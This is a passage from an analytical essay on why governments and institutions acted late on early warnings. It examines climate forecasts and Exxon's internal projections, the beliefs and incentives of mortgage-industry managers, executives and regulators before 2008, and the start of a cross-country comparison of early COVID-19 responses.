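They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. This delay made waiting for visible proof riskier, because much more warming would be unavoidable by the time the proof arrived. In the waiting rule, D could grow for years while thermometers showed very little. Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

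Charney's central estimate has held up well. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares it with the next four decades, when carbon dioxide rose by 21 percent and the planet warmed by 0.66°C. Those figures correspond to about 2.5°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, although this simple check ignores other gases and the oceans' delaying effect on warming. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C.

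Scientists grew more confident that the warming had begun and that people were causing it. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the recent warming was not natural variation. Many of his colleagues thought this was premature. Two years later the IPCC forecast about 1°C of further warming by 2025 if emissions continued unchecked (quoted in *Keeping it simple*, a paper by critics of the IPCC's models). But it did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for at least another decade.

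| Period | What scientists concluded | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming | Paid for research; the US also promoted synthetic fuels |
| 1990–1992 | About 1°C more warming by 2025; human effect not yet clearly detectable | Signed a framework treaty without binding limits |
| 1995–1997 | A "discernible human influence" on climate | Agreed binding limits for rich countries at Kyoto |
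| 2001 | People likely caused most of the recent warming (over 66 percent) | The US rejected Kyoto |
| 2007–2009 | Very likely (over 90 percent) | Failed to agree on binding limits at Copenhagen |
| 2013–2015 | Extremely likely (over 95 percent) | Wrote their own pledges under the Paris Agreement |
| 2021–2022 | Human influence "unequivocal" | The US passed large clean-energy subsidies |

In the 1992 treaty, governments also agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

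In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science. John Kerry, who wanted action on climate change, voted for it alongside Chuck Hagel, who doubted that the evidence justified a treaty. More accurate beliefs about the science could have changed Hagel's vote, but probably not Kerry's.

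### How good were the forecasts?

A government could reasonably have ignored these warnings if climate models were poor at prediction. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four had predicted too much warming, and three had predicted too little.

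A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because its authors misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming, ΔT, with the change in *forcing*, ΔF, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so they calculated

implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF.

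Suppose a model predicts 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of forcing, but forcing rises by only 0.8 watts and the world warms by 0.4°C. The formula gives 1.85°C for both the model and the real world, so the model had the physics right and its error came from the emissions it assumed. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

The scenario Hansen considered most plausible in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54 percent, largely because he expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The IPCC's 1990 projection was also too warm, because it assumed that forcing would grow 55 percent faster than it did. A minister who relied on either projection would have overestimated the warming, so these errors are a poor explanation for acting too late.

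Some of the early successes involved luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made their projected warming too fast, and also left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. These errors roughly cancelled out, but nobody in 1975 could have known that they would, so the models' later success is not evidence of how much a minister should have trusted them then. Charney's report is better evidence of what a careful reader could have believed at the time.

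Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate climate change, although critics have often accused them of exaggerating it. The paper calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than models had predicted, and the IPCC's projections left out the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and may fear attacks from sceptics.

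The IPCC's structure may add to this caution. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* (2026) argues that the panel's huge assessments tend to exclude high estimates to avoid public disagreement, and that governments lobby over the results.

The pattern is weaker for temperature, where Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction. Brysse and colleagues also drew on existing reviews of a few prominent predictions, not a random sample. Governments may well have underestimated sea level rise because their advisers did. But governments did so little in response to the central estimates that somewhat higher ones would probably not have changed much.

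### What Exxon knew

In 2015 journalists found internal documents showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of those warnings. A search of 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers found 16 temperature projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. For 12 of them, the scientists had built or run the model themselves, usually with academic colleagues.

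They then applied the same tests as Hausfather and colleagues. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, were consistent with later warming. Several projections were high and low versions of a single forecast, and counting each graph or table only once gives 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists.

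Exxon's public statements were very different from its own research. In 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of the merged company ExxonMobil, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. The company's scientists had predicted that the human effect would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their choices, though they report both ways of counting and took their method from earlier work. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes a defender of the company, who says its understanding of climate science developed along with that of other scientists.

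That is largely true, and it means Exxon was not keeping a vital secret from governments. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and officials could get equally good forecasts from their own scientists. But it does not explain why the company's public statements lagged behind.

The contrast between the memos and the public statements suggests bad incentives. But the memos show what Exxon's scientists thought, and Raymond may sincerely have disbelieved them. His interests as an oil executive could have made him more willing to believe that sunspots explained the warming.

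Other companies with similar interests behaved differently. According to *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, BP and Shell consistently acknowledged the human causes of climate change in the reports studied. ExxonMobil did not link fossil fuels to climate change in its annual report until 2018, and then only weakly. Selling oil evidently did not by itself lead a company to deny the science. Denial may have been more useful in Washington because it had a better chance of blocking a law there.

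### Did organised doubt cause delay?

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the wider campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A few prominent American physicists who had challenged the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain or the ozone layer went on to challenge climate science. Oreskes and Conway think these men mainly wanted to protect free markets from regulation. Industry groups had a more direct interest. Under a plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998, victory would come when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science.

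The campaign turned a conflict over who should pay into a dispute about facts. It probably found a willing audience, because people who dislike the remedy for a problem have a reason to doubt that the problem exists.

To work out how much delay the campaign caused, we have to estimate what the same oil companies, coal towns and motorists would have done without it. The Senate's 95–0 vote suggests that a treaty like Kyoto would still have failed. Most of the growth in global emissions since 1990 has come from China, India and other developing countries, where organised denial had much less influence. Some of the same people had also disputed the evidence on ozone without preventing a treaty in 1987.

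Norway comes close to being an example of a country with a financial interest in fossil fuels that did not deny climate change. It accepted the science and introduced a carbon tax in 1991, with exemptions for some industries, but kept expanding its oil and gas exports. Accurate beliefs led to some action at home but had little effect on the country's most profitable business.

Doubt probably mattered more in close votes. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap American emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. If the public had been less divided, the bill might have passed there too. Companies also would not have paid for the campaign unless they thought that beliefs affected policy, and they had good reason to judge this carefully. I therefore expect that doubt accounts for a meaningful part of the delay in the United States and a small part worldwide.

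### Free riding and distributive conflict

The best-known rival explanation is free riding, in which each country leaves emissions cuts to others because most of the benefit of its own cuts would go abroad. The earlier example with a 200 percent threshold had this problem.

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged this explanation in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argue that if governments mainly feared free riders, we would expect them to watch one another closely and reduce their own climate efforts when others defected. But when the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, the other parties brought the treaty into force without it. No country followed when President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

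Aklin and Mildenberger think the main obstacle to climate policy is distributive conflict within each country, between those who would lose from it, such as coal miners and the owners of power stations, and those who would gain. On this view, policy depends on which side is stronger, so it should change when power changes hands, even if other countries do nothing new. Free riding by other countries had little to do with policy reversals in Australia and France. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after a change of government and a bitter argument over household bills. France suspended a fuel tax increase in 2018 after mass protests by motorists.

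Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that this evidence does not refute free riding. In the simplest version of the theory, each country makes only the emissions cuts that are worthwhile for itself, regardless of what other countries do. Because it ignores the benefits to the rest of the world, it makes some cuts but too few. If so, Kyoto's survival shows only that its members did not retaliate, not that they were doing enough.

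Some evidence also suggests that voters care about other countries' efforts. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran experiments in ten major emitting countries. Support for ambitious policy rose when a foreign government promised unconditionally to cut emissions, but not when the promise depended on other countries acting too.

The two explanations are fairly compatible, and neither requires anyone to be wrong about the science. Free riding explains why even governments that care about the climate set their targets too low, and distributive conflict explains why policies come and go within a country while the global problem stays the same.

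*Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Isak Stoddard and colleagues, 2021) examines nine obstacles, including fossil fuel interests, weak international governance, inequality and high-carbon lifestyles, and concludes that the common thread is power. With so many causes, it is hard to say what evidence would count against this account. But one of the nine obstacles is partly a failure of belief. Economic models often assumed that future technology would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, which made slow emissions cuts look safer than they were. Policymakers who accepted the science of warming could therefore still be misled about how long they could wait.

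### Costs, certainty and policy in 2026

Global emissions may be close to a peak. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, roughly two thirds more than in 1990. Part of the fall is due to the conflict with Iran, which reduced oil use. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the range of the estimate as a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

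The longer trend is more encouraging, as total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before. Clean energy has also become cheap. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010, and electricity from onshore wind about 70 percent less. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in global energy demand.

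Lower costs might do more than greater certainty to move a government past the action threshold, C/L. If a government already thinks harm is 90 percent likely, complete certainty raises the expected benefit of acting by only about a ninth, while a 90 percent fall in the cost of acting lowers the threshold to a tenth of what it was. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because solar power is only one part of the cost of cutting emissions. But the timing is consistent with costs mattering more. The IPCC became much more confident between 2001 and 2007 while emissions were growing quickly, and growth slowed only after prices fell.

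American policy has moved in the opposite direction from the evidence and the prices. In 2025 Congress cut back many of the clean-energy subsidies it had passed in 2022. A group of House Republicans had asked to keep the tax credits, which supported projects in their districts, but nearly all of them voted for the cuts. Party loyalty evidently outweighed local gains, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of distributive conflict.

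On 12 February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health. The finding was a legal basis for regulating those emissions, and Massachusetts, California and others challenged its repeal in a case that was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Environmental and health groups have also sued over the repeal procedure (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In September the EPA also repealed carbon limits for power plants, claiming savings of more than $300 billion (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*).

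In September 2025 the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. The EPA's main argument for rescinding the finding was that the Clean Air Act does not give it the authority to regulate these emissions. It also argued that regulating American vehicles would be "futile".

In a July 2026 court motion, quoted by their critic Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, the challengers say the EPA first defended this second argument with a report by climate sceptics, then replaced the report with a new analysis and kept the same conclusion. If they are right, the sceptics' report was not essential to the decision. An argument from futility also resembles free riding, since any one country's cars make only a small difference, and people could still make it if everyone agreed about the science.

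Falling costs therefore seem to have slowed emissions more than growing certainty did, although they have not guaranteed supportive policy. Government policy helped bring those costs down. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, partly out of concern about the climate, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. The early warnings persuaded a few governments to pay for solar panels while they were expensive, which lowered the price for other governments too, including those that had ignored the warnings.

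## What private trades, pay and supervision reveal about 2008

In 2005, a trader who expected American house prices to crash could still have earned a bonus by selling mortgage securities, because the buyers would bear the losses. She would have had no such reason to buy a second house for herself.

### The managers' own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used this idea to test whether people in the mortgage securities business saw the crash coming. They began with the 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They sampled names from the list, with extra people from prominent firms such as Lehman Brothers, until they had 400 who worked on mortgages and could be found in public records. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, who priced and traded the securities but did not run their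 firms. Deeds and tax records showed which homes they had bought and sold.

The researchers compared these managers with two other groups of 400 people each. The first was stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of housing. The second was lawyers who did not practise real estate law and were matched to the managers by age and location.

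If managers had known that a crash was coming, they might have sold homes beforehand. In 2005 the managers gave up 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. The differences in 2004 and 2006 were small and gave no sign that the managers were selling early.

Selling at the right moment is difficult and moving house is expensive, so a fairer test is whether the managers avoided buying more property. They bought more than the other groups in 2005, making 12.1 purchases of second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. Only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. The gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York.

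Cheng and colleagues then compared each person's home trading from 2000 to 2010 with keeping the homes they owned at the start. Trading reduced the managers' returns by about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'. The managers' average home purchase also rose from 3.2 times income before the boom to 3.4 times during it, much like the analysts'. If the managers had expected their bonuses to end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes.

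The managers' home purchases show no clear sign that they protected themselves in other ways. They borrowed about 80 percent of the price throughout the period, as the other groups did, and they did not favour states where lenders have trouble pursuing a defaulter's other assets. But the researchers could not see their other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing through the stock market.

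### How much the house purchases prove

With roughly 300 homeowners in each group, a gap of five purchases per 100 homeowners is only about 15 houses, which is weak evidence that the managers were unusually reckless. The evidence that they were not unusually careful is stronger, because all four tests support it. But the averages would barely have changed if one manager in twenty had foreseen the crash and stopped buying.

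Top executives might also have known more than their staff, but Cheng and colleagues reply that middle managers were closer to the mortgages, and that the emails released in lawsuits calling mortgage securities garbage rarely came from top executives. Those emails suggest that some people knowingly sold bad products. But a trader can know that one bundle of loans is bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. In their working paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) stress that their results do not contradict the evidence that bad incentives led lenders to relax their standards.

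A more serious limitation is that people may buy a house even when they think a crash is quite likely. Suppose a manager gave a 20 percent chance to a 30 percent fall in prices and otherwise expected an 8 percent rise. Her expected gain would be 0.4 percent, and she could also live in the house. The purchases rule out that managers were confident a crash was coming, but not that they saw a 20 percent risk of one, which would have been reason enough for a regulator to act.

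The managers' beliefs may have depended on their jobs. Managers whose firms sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers whose firms bought the securities, by about 6 percentage points. Employees of the firms that did worst in the crisis also did worse than employees of the firms that did best. Bénabou's model of shared denial would predict this, since these people had the most to lose from bad news. It also fits Kling's suggestion that the industry selected people who believed in the boom.

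A preliminary draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) included a group of real estate lawyers, who bought less aggressively during the boom and did better than the managers. This suggests that people who knew the housing market but had less at stake could see the danger. However, the published paper does not use this group, and the draft found no significant difference in performance between the managers and the two uninformed groups, so the result is probably weak evidence.

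### A 5 percent chance of meltdown

The banks' own research gives a more precise picture of what the industry expected. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the rise in foreclosures into two parts. If f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time, then

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how prices change over time. An analyst could have missed the crisis by getting either one wrong.

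To find out which it was, they read what five large banks had written about subprime mortgages from 2004 to 2006. The most useful report dates from August 2005. Gerardi and colleagues disguised the bank's name, but Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, identify it as Lehman Brothers. Its analysts predicted the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios, three of them favourable:

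| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted losses on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three favourable scenarios | Rise by 5 to 11 percent a year | 80 percent | 1 to 6 percent |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise by 5 percent a year | 15 percent | 11.1 percent |
| Meltdown | Fall by 5 percent a year for three years, then rise by 5 percent a year | 5 percent | 17.1 percent |

Prices fell slightly more than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the forecast for losses on such loans was about 22 percent. Lehman's analysts had therefore estimated the effect of falling prices fairly well but misjudged how likely prices were to fall.

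One crash cannot prove that a 5 percent probability was too low, since events that unlikely sometimes happen. Analysts at another bank pointed out that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Gerardi and colleagues think it was "genuinely possible" at the start of 2005 to believe that prices would not fall substantially.

But there was also public evidence that house prices could fall. They had risen 1.4 percent a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000, then over 7 percent a year for the next five years. The hedge fund manager John Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini calculated that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their earlier trend. Analysts at a third bank warned in November 2005 that the reassuring history was not adjusted for inflation, and that real prices had fallen many times.

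Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of miscalibration than a single missed crash. In its monthly updates on house prices, one bank announced "stronger stabilization signs" in January 2007 and "continued stabilization" in March. It put prices "near the bottom" in September, but its November headline began with "UGLY!"

These analysts worked for banks that sold mortgage securities, so they had a reason to sound optimistic. They had less reason to publish a prediction of 17 percent losses, which makes that prediction easier to trust. If self-interest distorted their work, it probably distorted the probabilities, which nobody could check at the time.

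Even the 5 percent figure should have worried some investors. Only the meltdown scenario threatened securities with the top rating of AAA, which are supposed to be almost risk-free. According to the rating agency Standard & Poor's, just 0.07 percent of the AAA mortgage securities it had rated between 1978 and 2004 had defaulted.

Standard & Poor's made a different mistake from the banks. In September 2005 it considered a scenario in which house prices fell by 30 percent for half the loans and 10 percent for the rest. It predicted total losses of 5.8 percent, less than half of what one bank's analysts expected under the same conditions.

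### Warnings on another floor

Foote and colleagues use this evidence to dispute the popular story that financial insiders knowingly exploited ignorant outsiders. They argue that insiders should have made money if the story were true. But six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into two of the firm's hedge funds that failed. Some of the biggest winners were newcomers to the mortgage market, including Paulson, whose fund made $15 billion.

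They also argue that investors who distrusted a seller would have paid less or walked away, as a sensible buyer does when a used car has a broken odometer. Investors knew that many borrowers had not documented their incomes, but they bought the securities anyway because they expected rising house prices to cover any losses from defaults.

The argument is weaker for individual employees than for firms, because a bank can lose billions on trades that earned its employees large bonuses. Foote and colleagues recognise this problem in the case of UBS. Its mortgage analysts had published research showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the riskier slices of subprime securities. Meanwhile, UBS was creating and buying CDOs made from those slices.

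One of the analysts, Tom Zimmerman, began warning about mortgage quality in 2005, according to a former colleague's account in stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*. In February 2007 he named six subprime bonds that he expected to default. Foote and colleagues suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened to them.

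The two groups of analysts also used different methods. The mortgage analysts modelled individual loans, so they could test what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. The CDO analysts looked at how often the slices had got into trouble together in the past. This had rarely happened, because house prices had not fallen nationally. Investors eventually lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA securities made directly from mortgages in 2006, but on about 90 percent of the AAA slices of CDOs. Banks paid the rating agencies for both kinds of rating, so that conflict of interest does not explain why the CDO ratings were so much worse.

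The economist Löffler (2009) also concludes that standard risk models could have warned banks of the crash, but that risk managers either failed to use the models or had their warnings overruled by their bosses. A better forecast would have helped the managers who failed to use the models, but probably not those who were overruled.

### What executives took home

From 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman together collected $491 million in cash bonuses and sold shares worth $1,966 million, an average of about $246 million each. These totals come from Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann's *The Wages of Failure* (2010), as reported in The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009), named after Lehman's chief executive. *The Wages of Failure* challenged an assumption many commentators made after the two firms collapsed, that their leaders had lost their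 fortunes too and therefore could not have gambled on purpose.

Pay like this can make a disastrous strategy attractive. Suppose a risky strategy would pay an executive $20 million a year for eight years and then destroy the bank, while a safe one would pay her $10 million a year over the same period and leave her with shares worth $50 million. She would make $160 million from the risky strategy and $130 million from the safe one, so she might choose the risky one even if she knew it would destroy the bank.

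But the totals do not show that the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman reasoned this way. The totals cover nine years, and wealthy people often sell shares in their own company to spread their risk. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude only that the influence of incentives on risk-taking "should not be dismissed".

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) looked at a wider group of banks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that chief executives did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis and suffered enormous losses as a result. An earlier version also reported no evidence that the executives had hedged against a fall in the share price. Banks that paid a larger fraction of compensation in cash bonuses did no worse than others, and those whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better and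 possibly worse.

The two sets of facts are compatible. An executive can take out $200 million over several years, keep a large holding because he believes in the company, and then lose the whole holding. The money he has already taken makes him less afraid of the company failing, and the shares he kept suggest he did not expect it to fail. In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton compared the two views by studying 14 of the largest American financial institutions, and found more support for the view of Bebchuk and colleagues.

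Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results are also consistent with a different incentive problem, because what is good for a bank's shareholders may be bad for the public. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while creditors, taxpayers and laid-off workers bear much of the loss from a collapse. Even an executive who served shareholders perfectly would therefore tolerate too much risk before becoming cautious. This could explain why banks whose executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests did no better.

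### Misreported loans

The evidence of fraud is harder to reconcile with honest error. The finance professor John Griffin reviewed it in *Ten Years of Evidence: Was Fraud a Force in the Financial Crisis?* (2021) and concluded that the banks that assembled mortgage securities knowingly misreported important facts about the loans, that appraisers routinely inflated home values, and that rating agencies gave increasingly generous ratings to please the banks. Lenders that committed fraud gained market share.

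*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), by Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin, compared what sellers told investors about each mortgage with independent records. It found false information about the borrower's stake in the home for 7 to 14 percent of loans. These loans defaulted about 70 percent more often than similar ones. It is a problem for the used-car argument that investors did not pay less for the pools that contained these loans, evidently because they had not noticed the deception.

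Someone who hides a borrower's second mortgage knows she is deceiving the loan's buyer, whatever she thinks about house prices. But she may expect the deception to do no harm, since a borrower in trouble can sell the house at a profit as long as prices keep rising. Optimism about prices and dishonesty about loans therefore reinforced each other.

Researchers disagree about how much bad loans contributed to the crisis. Gerardi and colleagues found that the average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004, so looser lending standards alone cannot explain the wave of defaults. Griffin replies that dubious credit flowed into particular neighbourhoods and drove up prices there before they crashed. If so, fraud helped cause the price collapse that the analysts failed to predict.

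### Lenient supervisors and lobbying

Regulators could have restrained the banks even if the banks' employees had no wish to be careful. The best evidence of distorted incentives among bank supervisors comes from the United States, where federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules.

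Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to raise them again. Banks failed more often where state examiners were especially lenient. Since the rotation between federal and state examiners did not depend on a bank's condition, differences between banks cannot explain the gap in ratings. The researchers attribute it mainly to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

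This is unusually clean evidence that an examiner's institutional position affected supervision. But the rotation did not include the largest Wall Street firms, so it has little bearing on who should have stopped Lehman.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), by Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, found that between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, borrowers fell behind more often in areas where these lenders had grown quickly. These lenders' share prices also rose unusually strongly when the government announced its bailout.

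These lenders may have taken more risk because they expected political protection. But lenders who thought their loans were safe would also have lobbied against rules restricting those loans, so we can't tell from the correlation whether expecting protection led them to take more risk.

### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment on whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and Securities and Exchange Commission chair Arthur Levitt publicly objected the same day, saying her inquiry could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. In September the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management showed how dangerous these derivatives could be, but in October Congress temporarily barred Born's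 agency from writing new rules for them.

Born left office in 1999, and a law passed in December 2000 exempted most such contracts from regulation. AIG later used credit default swaps to insure mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay the claims.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for her defeat, because her opponents had read her questions and knew about the hedge fund. They disagreed with her about whether large financial firms would police themselves. Greenspan seems to have sincerely believed they would. In October 2008 he told Congress that he was in "shocked disbelief" at their failure to protect their own shareholders, which was an embarrassing admission. But banks profited from the unregulated market and lobbied to keep it that way, and Rubin joined Citigroup in 1999. Self-interest probably helped Greenspan's side win, even if it did not shape his opinion.

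In 1998, Born was not predicting a mortgage crisis, and credit default swaps were still a small market, so it is easy to give her too much credit in hindsight. She proposed finding out more about a risk, which would have taken little effort or money. Blocking that proposal looks worse than failing to foresee the 2008 crisis.

### Blindness at the IMF

Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) earned no bonuses from mortgage securities, yet they also missed the danger. The fund's Independent Evaluation Office examined their work from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) and blamed groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a general assumption that a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely. IMF economists had often praised the American financial system for the innovations that later failed.

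The evaluators also found that staff had little incentive to express contrary views, and that some felt unable to challenge the governments of the largest member countries. Still, the IMF's failure shows that people could be badly wrong about the financial system even when their pay gave them no reason to be, which makes it easier to believe that bankers were sincerely optimistic.

### The divided verdict of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission

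Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to determine what had caused the crisis, but its ten members split along party lines. In January 2011 the six appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. They blamed failures of regulation, reckless risk-taking and a breakdown in ethics, and wrote that "alarm bells were clanging" inside banks and regulatory offices.

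Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought this account relied too much on American regulation. They pointed out that several European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles. The fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate dissent blaming government policies that encouraged risky mortgages. The 2012 draft by Cheng and colleagues quotes an objection from one of the dissents that warning signs are "most visible in hindsight".

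The majority was right that there had been warnings, as Zimmerman's work at UBS shows, but the house purchases and the banks' forecasts suggest that most people in the industry did not believe them. The securitization managers, most of the banks' analysts and the IMF look blind on the main question, whether house prices would collapse. The lenders and banks that falsified loan information look compromised, as do the state examiners to a lesser degree. The rating agencies and the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman seem to have been both blind and compromised. The executives profited from risks they probably also underestimated.

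The Federal Reserve is harder to excuse than the analysts, because it could have acted without predicting a crash. It had been able to ban unfair or deceptive practices by all mortgage lenders since 1994, but it did not issue broad rules for subprime loans until July 2008. The Commission estimated that the crisis destroyed about $11 trillion of household wealth. If rules requiring lenders to check borrowers' incomes could have prevented even a tenth of that loss, their expected benefit would have been about $55 billion, assuming a 5 percent chance of a crash. To justify such rules, the Fed needed to realise how much damage a fall in house prices could do, but it did not need a better estimate of the probability than Lehman's.

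## Comparing countries' first responses to COVID-19

Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day news of the unexplained pneumonia reached the World Health Organization. Most European governments did not enforce social distancing until March. By the end of January, all these governments could read the same public reports, so access to the facts can't explain much of the difference in timing. Comparing countries therefore seems a good way to find out what else slowed governments down.

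Governments that read the same reports may still draw different conclusions, so a slow government may have had the information but misjudged the risk. Comparing countries also cannot reveal a mistake that nearly all of them made.

### Clocks, borders and tests

France and Turkey both closed their schools on 16 March 2020. France had found its first case on 24 January and Turkey on 11 March, so France took 52 days from its first case and Turkey took 5. Comparing calendar dates makes them look equally fast, but ignores that the virus had been in France for much longer. Many studies of response speed count from the first case, which makes countries look faster if the virus reached them late, or if they tested few people and so found their first case late.

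Geography mattered too. Tang, Caniza and colleagues (2022) point out in *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* that Australia and New Zealand have no land borders. They also note that skiers returning from the Alps spread the virus through western Europe, while much of eastern Europe escaped the early wave.

The ranking of countries also depends on the measure. Ginzburg, Barasche-Berdah and colleagues (2023), in *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, recorded the dates of ten public health measures across 50 countries. Turkey, Italy and the United States were the first members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to restrict entry from affected areas. Italy and the United States were then slow to restrict their own citizens, and both had severe first waves. These choices can be consistent because a government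 gives up little by turning away foreign travellers. It may do so at a 5 percent risk of disaster and still think that risk far too low to justify closing schools.

South Korea never ordered a national lockdown, a complete border closure or the closure of non-essential shops, but it was among the fastest countries at testing people and tracing their contacts. A study of lockdown dates would count it among the countries that never acted.

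### Preparedness scores, trust and overconfidence

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked countries by their ability to handle epidemics. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second, Vietnam 50th and China 51st. If weak institutional capacity were the main reason for poor responses, we would expect these scores to predict how countries fared.

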